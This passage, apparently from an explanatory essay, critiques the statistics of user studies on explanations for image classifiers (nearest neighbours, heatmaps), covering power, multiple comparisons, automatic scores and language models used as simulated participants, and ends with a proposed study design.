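independent ones. In the 2021 dog experiment, the scores of people who saw only the confidence score had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Chance alone would have produced about 8.9 over 30 questions. This implies a ρ of about 0.02, so the group's 1,050 answers were worth roughly 640 independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by comparing each person's total score.

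Comparing total scores ignores differences between photographs. Neighbours may help a lot with a photograph of a bee-eater but hurt with one of a mountain dog, so a new set of photographs could give a different average. Only about two people saw each photograph with each display, which is too few to tell whether the display helped with that photograph. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which treats both the people and the photographs as samples from larger populations.

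The number of comparisons is also a concern. Five displays make ten pairs, or 20 across the two collections in the 2021 experiment. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests gives a corrected threshold of 0.5% for the ten pairs in each collection. This correction is only a rough guide because the tests overlap. Judging from the published averages and spreads, none of the 2021 differences would meet the corrected threshold. The clearest, between neighbours and the control heatmap on ImageNet, has a p-value of about 0.015.

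The same correction affects the benefit of boxes on bird photographs in the 2022 study, where six displays make 15 pairs and the threshold drops to 0.33%. By a rough calculation, the gains for EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr both have p-values of about 1%, so neither would pass. If the researchers had named these in advance as the only two comparisons of interest, the threshold would have been 2.5% and both would have passed. Naming the main comparisons in advance can make the same data much more convincing.

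### Samples too small for the effects

A simple calculation shows how many people a study would need to detect the 3.64-point gap between neighbours and confidence alone on ImageNet. The pooled standard deviation of the individual scores is 7.16 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7.16² ÷ 3.64² ≈ 61 people.

The experiment compared 34 people who saw neighbours with 30 who saw confidence alone. A study with groups of this size has only about a 52% chance of detecting such a gap.

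The groups are also so small that a difference must reach about 3.5 points to be significant. If the true difference is only two points, any significant result will therefore exaggerate it. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 200 people per group.

The lack of a significant difference between the three heatmaps in 2021 doesn't show that they work equally well. The same applies to HIVE, which had 50 people per study. Individual scores for judging single bird predictions had standard deviations of 21 to 36 points. Even with a standard deviation of 25, a study would need about 390 people per group to detect a five-point difference.

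Asking each person more questions could partly substitute for recruiting more people. On ImageNet, the scores of users who saw only the classifier's confidence varied about as much as chance would predict for 30 questions, so doubling the number of questions would have roughly halved the number of people needed. This would work less well for the dog images, where people differed more in ability, and a longer session might also make participants careless.

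### Automatic scores in place of people

Researchers often score heatmaps by computer instead of testing them on people. They check whether the strongest colour falls on the object and measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with a box people have drawn around the object.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with users' accuracy on photographs the classifier had labelled correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet. The correlations for GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections were between −0.12 and 0.07. In HIVE, the correlation with people's confidence was also close to zero.

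These correlations may understate the relationship, because accuracy on a single photograph is very noisy with only about two users per photograph. If its reliability were 0.3 (an assumed figure, on a scale from 0 to 1), a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.22. The comparison also left out wrong labels, where users most need help.

More fundamentally, the scores are likely to be weakly related to usefulness because they measure only location, and people rarely need help finding an object in plain view. Müller reports that even badly distorted heatmaps usually did not reduce people's performance. But in a simulated quality-control task, where people had to find a defect, misplaced highlights did more harm than any other kind of AI error. So location scores might predict usefulness for tasks that involve searching. They can't be used to compare heatmaps with similar images, which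 don't highlight anything.

### Language models in place of people

A newer idea is to use AI models as participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published user studies for 14 multimodal models, which can process both text and images. It tested whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

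The average correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions, a random ordering has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct ordering half the time.

The test of nearest neighbours used tables and text instead of images, following Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies. On incomes, all 14 models' orderings of the conditions correlated positively with the human ordering, and four matched it exactly. But the human ordering came from 13 people, who were almost equally accurate alone and with highlighted features, so a model that swapped those two conditions was not clearly wrong. The models in the control condition also received no AI advice, so any gain over that condition could have come from the advice instead of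 the examples.

The models did so well on biographies without explanations that explanations could help only a little, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. Bird photographs could cause the same problem, since a model that already recognises a song sparrow doesn't need similar training examples.

A model can misjudge how accurate people are and still rank the displays correctly if its error is similar for every display. Suppose that people are three points more accurate with neighbours than with heatmaps. A model that overestimates both by five points still ranks neighbours first, but one that overestimates heatmaps by six points and neighbours by one ranks heatmaps first. Small differences are therefore the hardest to reproduce. Across 26 comparisons, Kenny and colleagues found that models agreed with people more often where the human difference was larger (a correlation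 of 0.54). The differences between neighbours and heatmaps are mostly a few points. The researchers recommend using models alongside user studies, not instead of them. Models would probably be most useful for weeding out poor displays before a study with people.

### A study that could settle the comparison

A study of bird photographs could avoid most of these weaknesses with the following design.

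| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Classifier | One current model, with the same photographs, labels and confidence scores for every group that sees its output |
| Photographs | Species agreed by several experts beforehand, with about 14% of the classifier's labels wrong |
| Task | Name the species from a short list, or refer the photograph to an expert |
| Groups | No classifier; label and confidence only; and label and confidence with random images of the predicted class, nearest neighbours, a control heatmap, a real heatmap, or neighbours and a real heatmap |
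| Scoring | Costs of mistakes and referrals fixed in advance, with results for right and wrong labels also reported separately |
| Main comparison | Nearest neighbours against the real heatmap, announced in advance and analysed with a model that allows for differences between people and between photographs |

If each person judged 60 photographs, eight or nine would have wrong labels. Assuming that individual rates of rejecting wrong labels had a standard deviation of 20 points, each group would need

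2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 250 people

to detect a five-point difference. Seven groups make 1,750 people. At the hourly pay of the 2022 study and the pace of the 2021 one, their wages would come to about $28,000. Kim and colleagues, who paid about $70 for one of their studies with 50 people, say that the greater obstacles are usually the time and expertise needed to design a study and build its screens.
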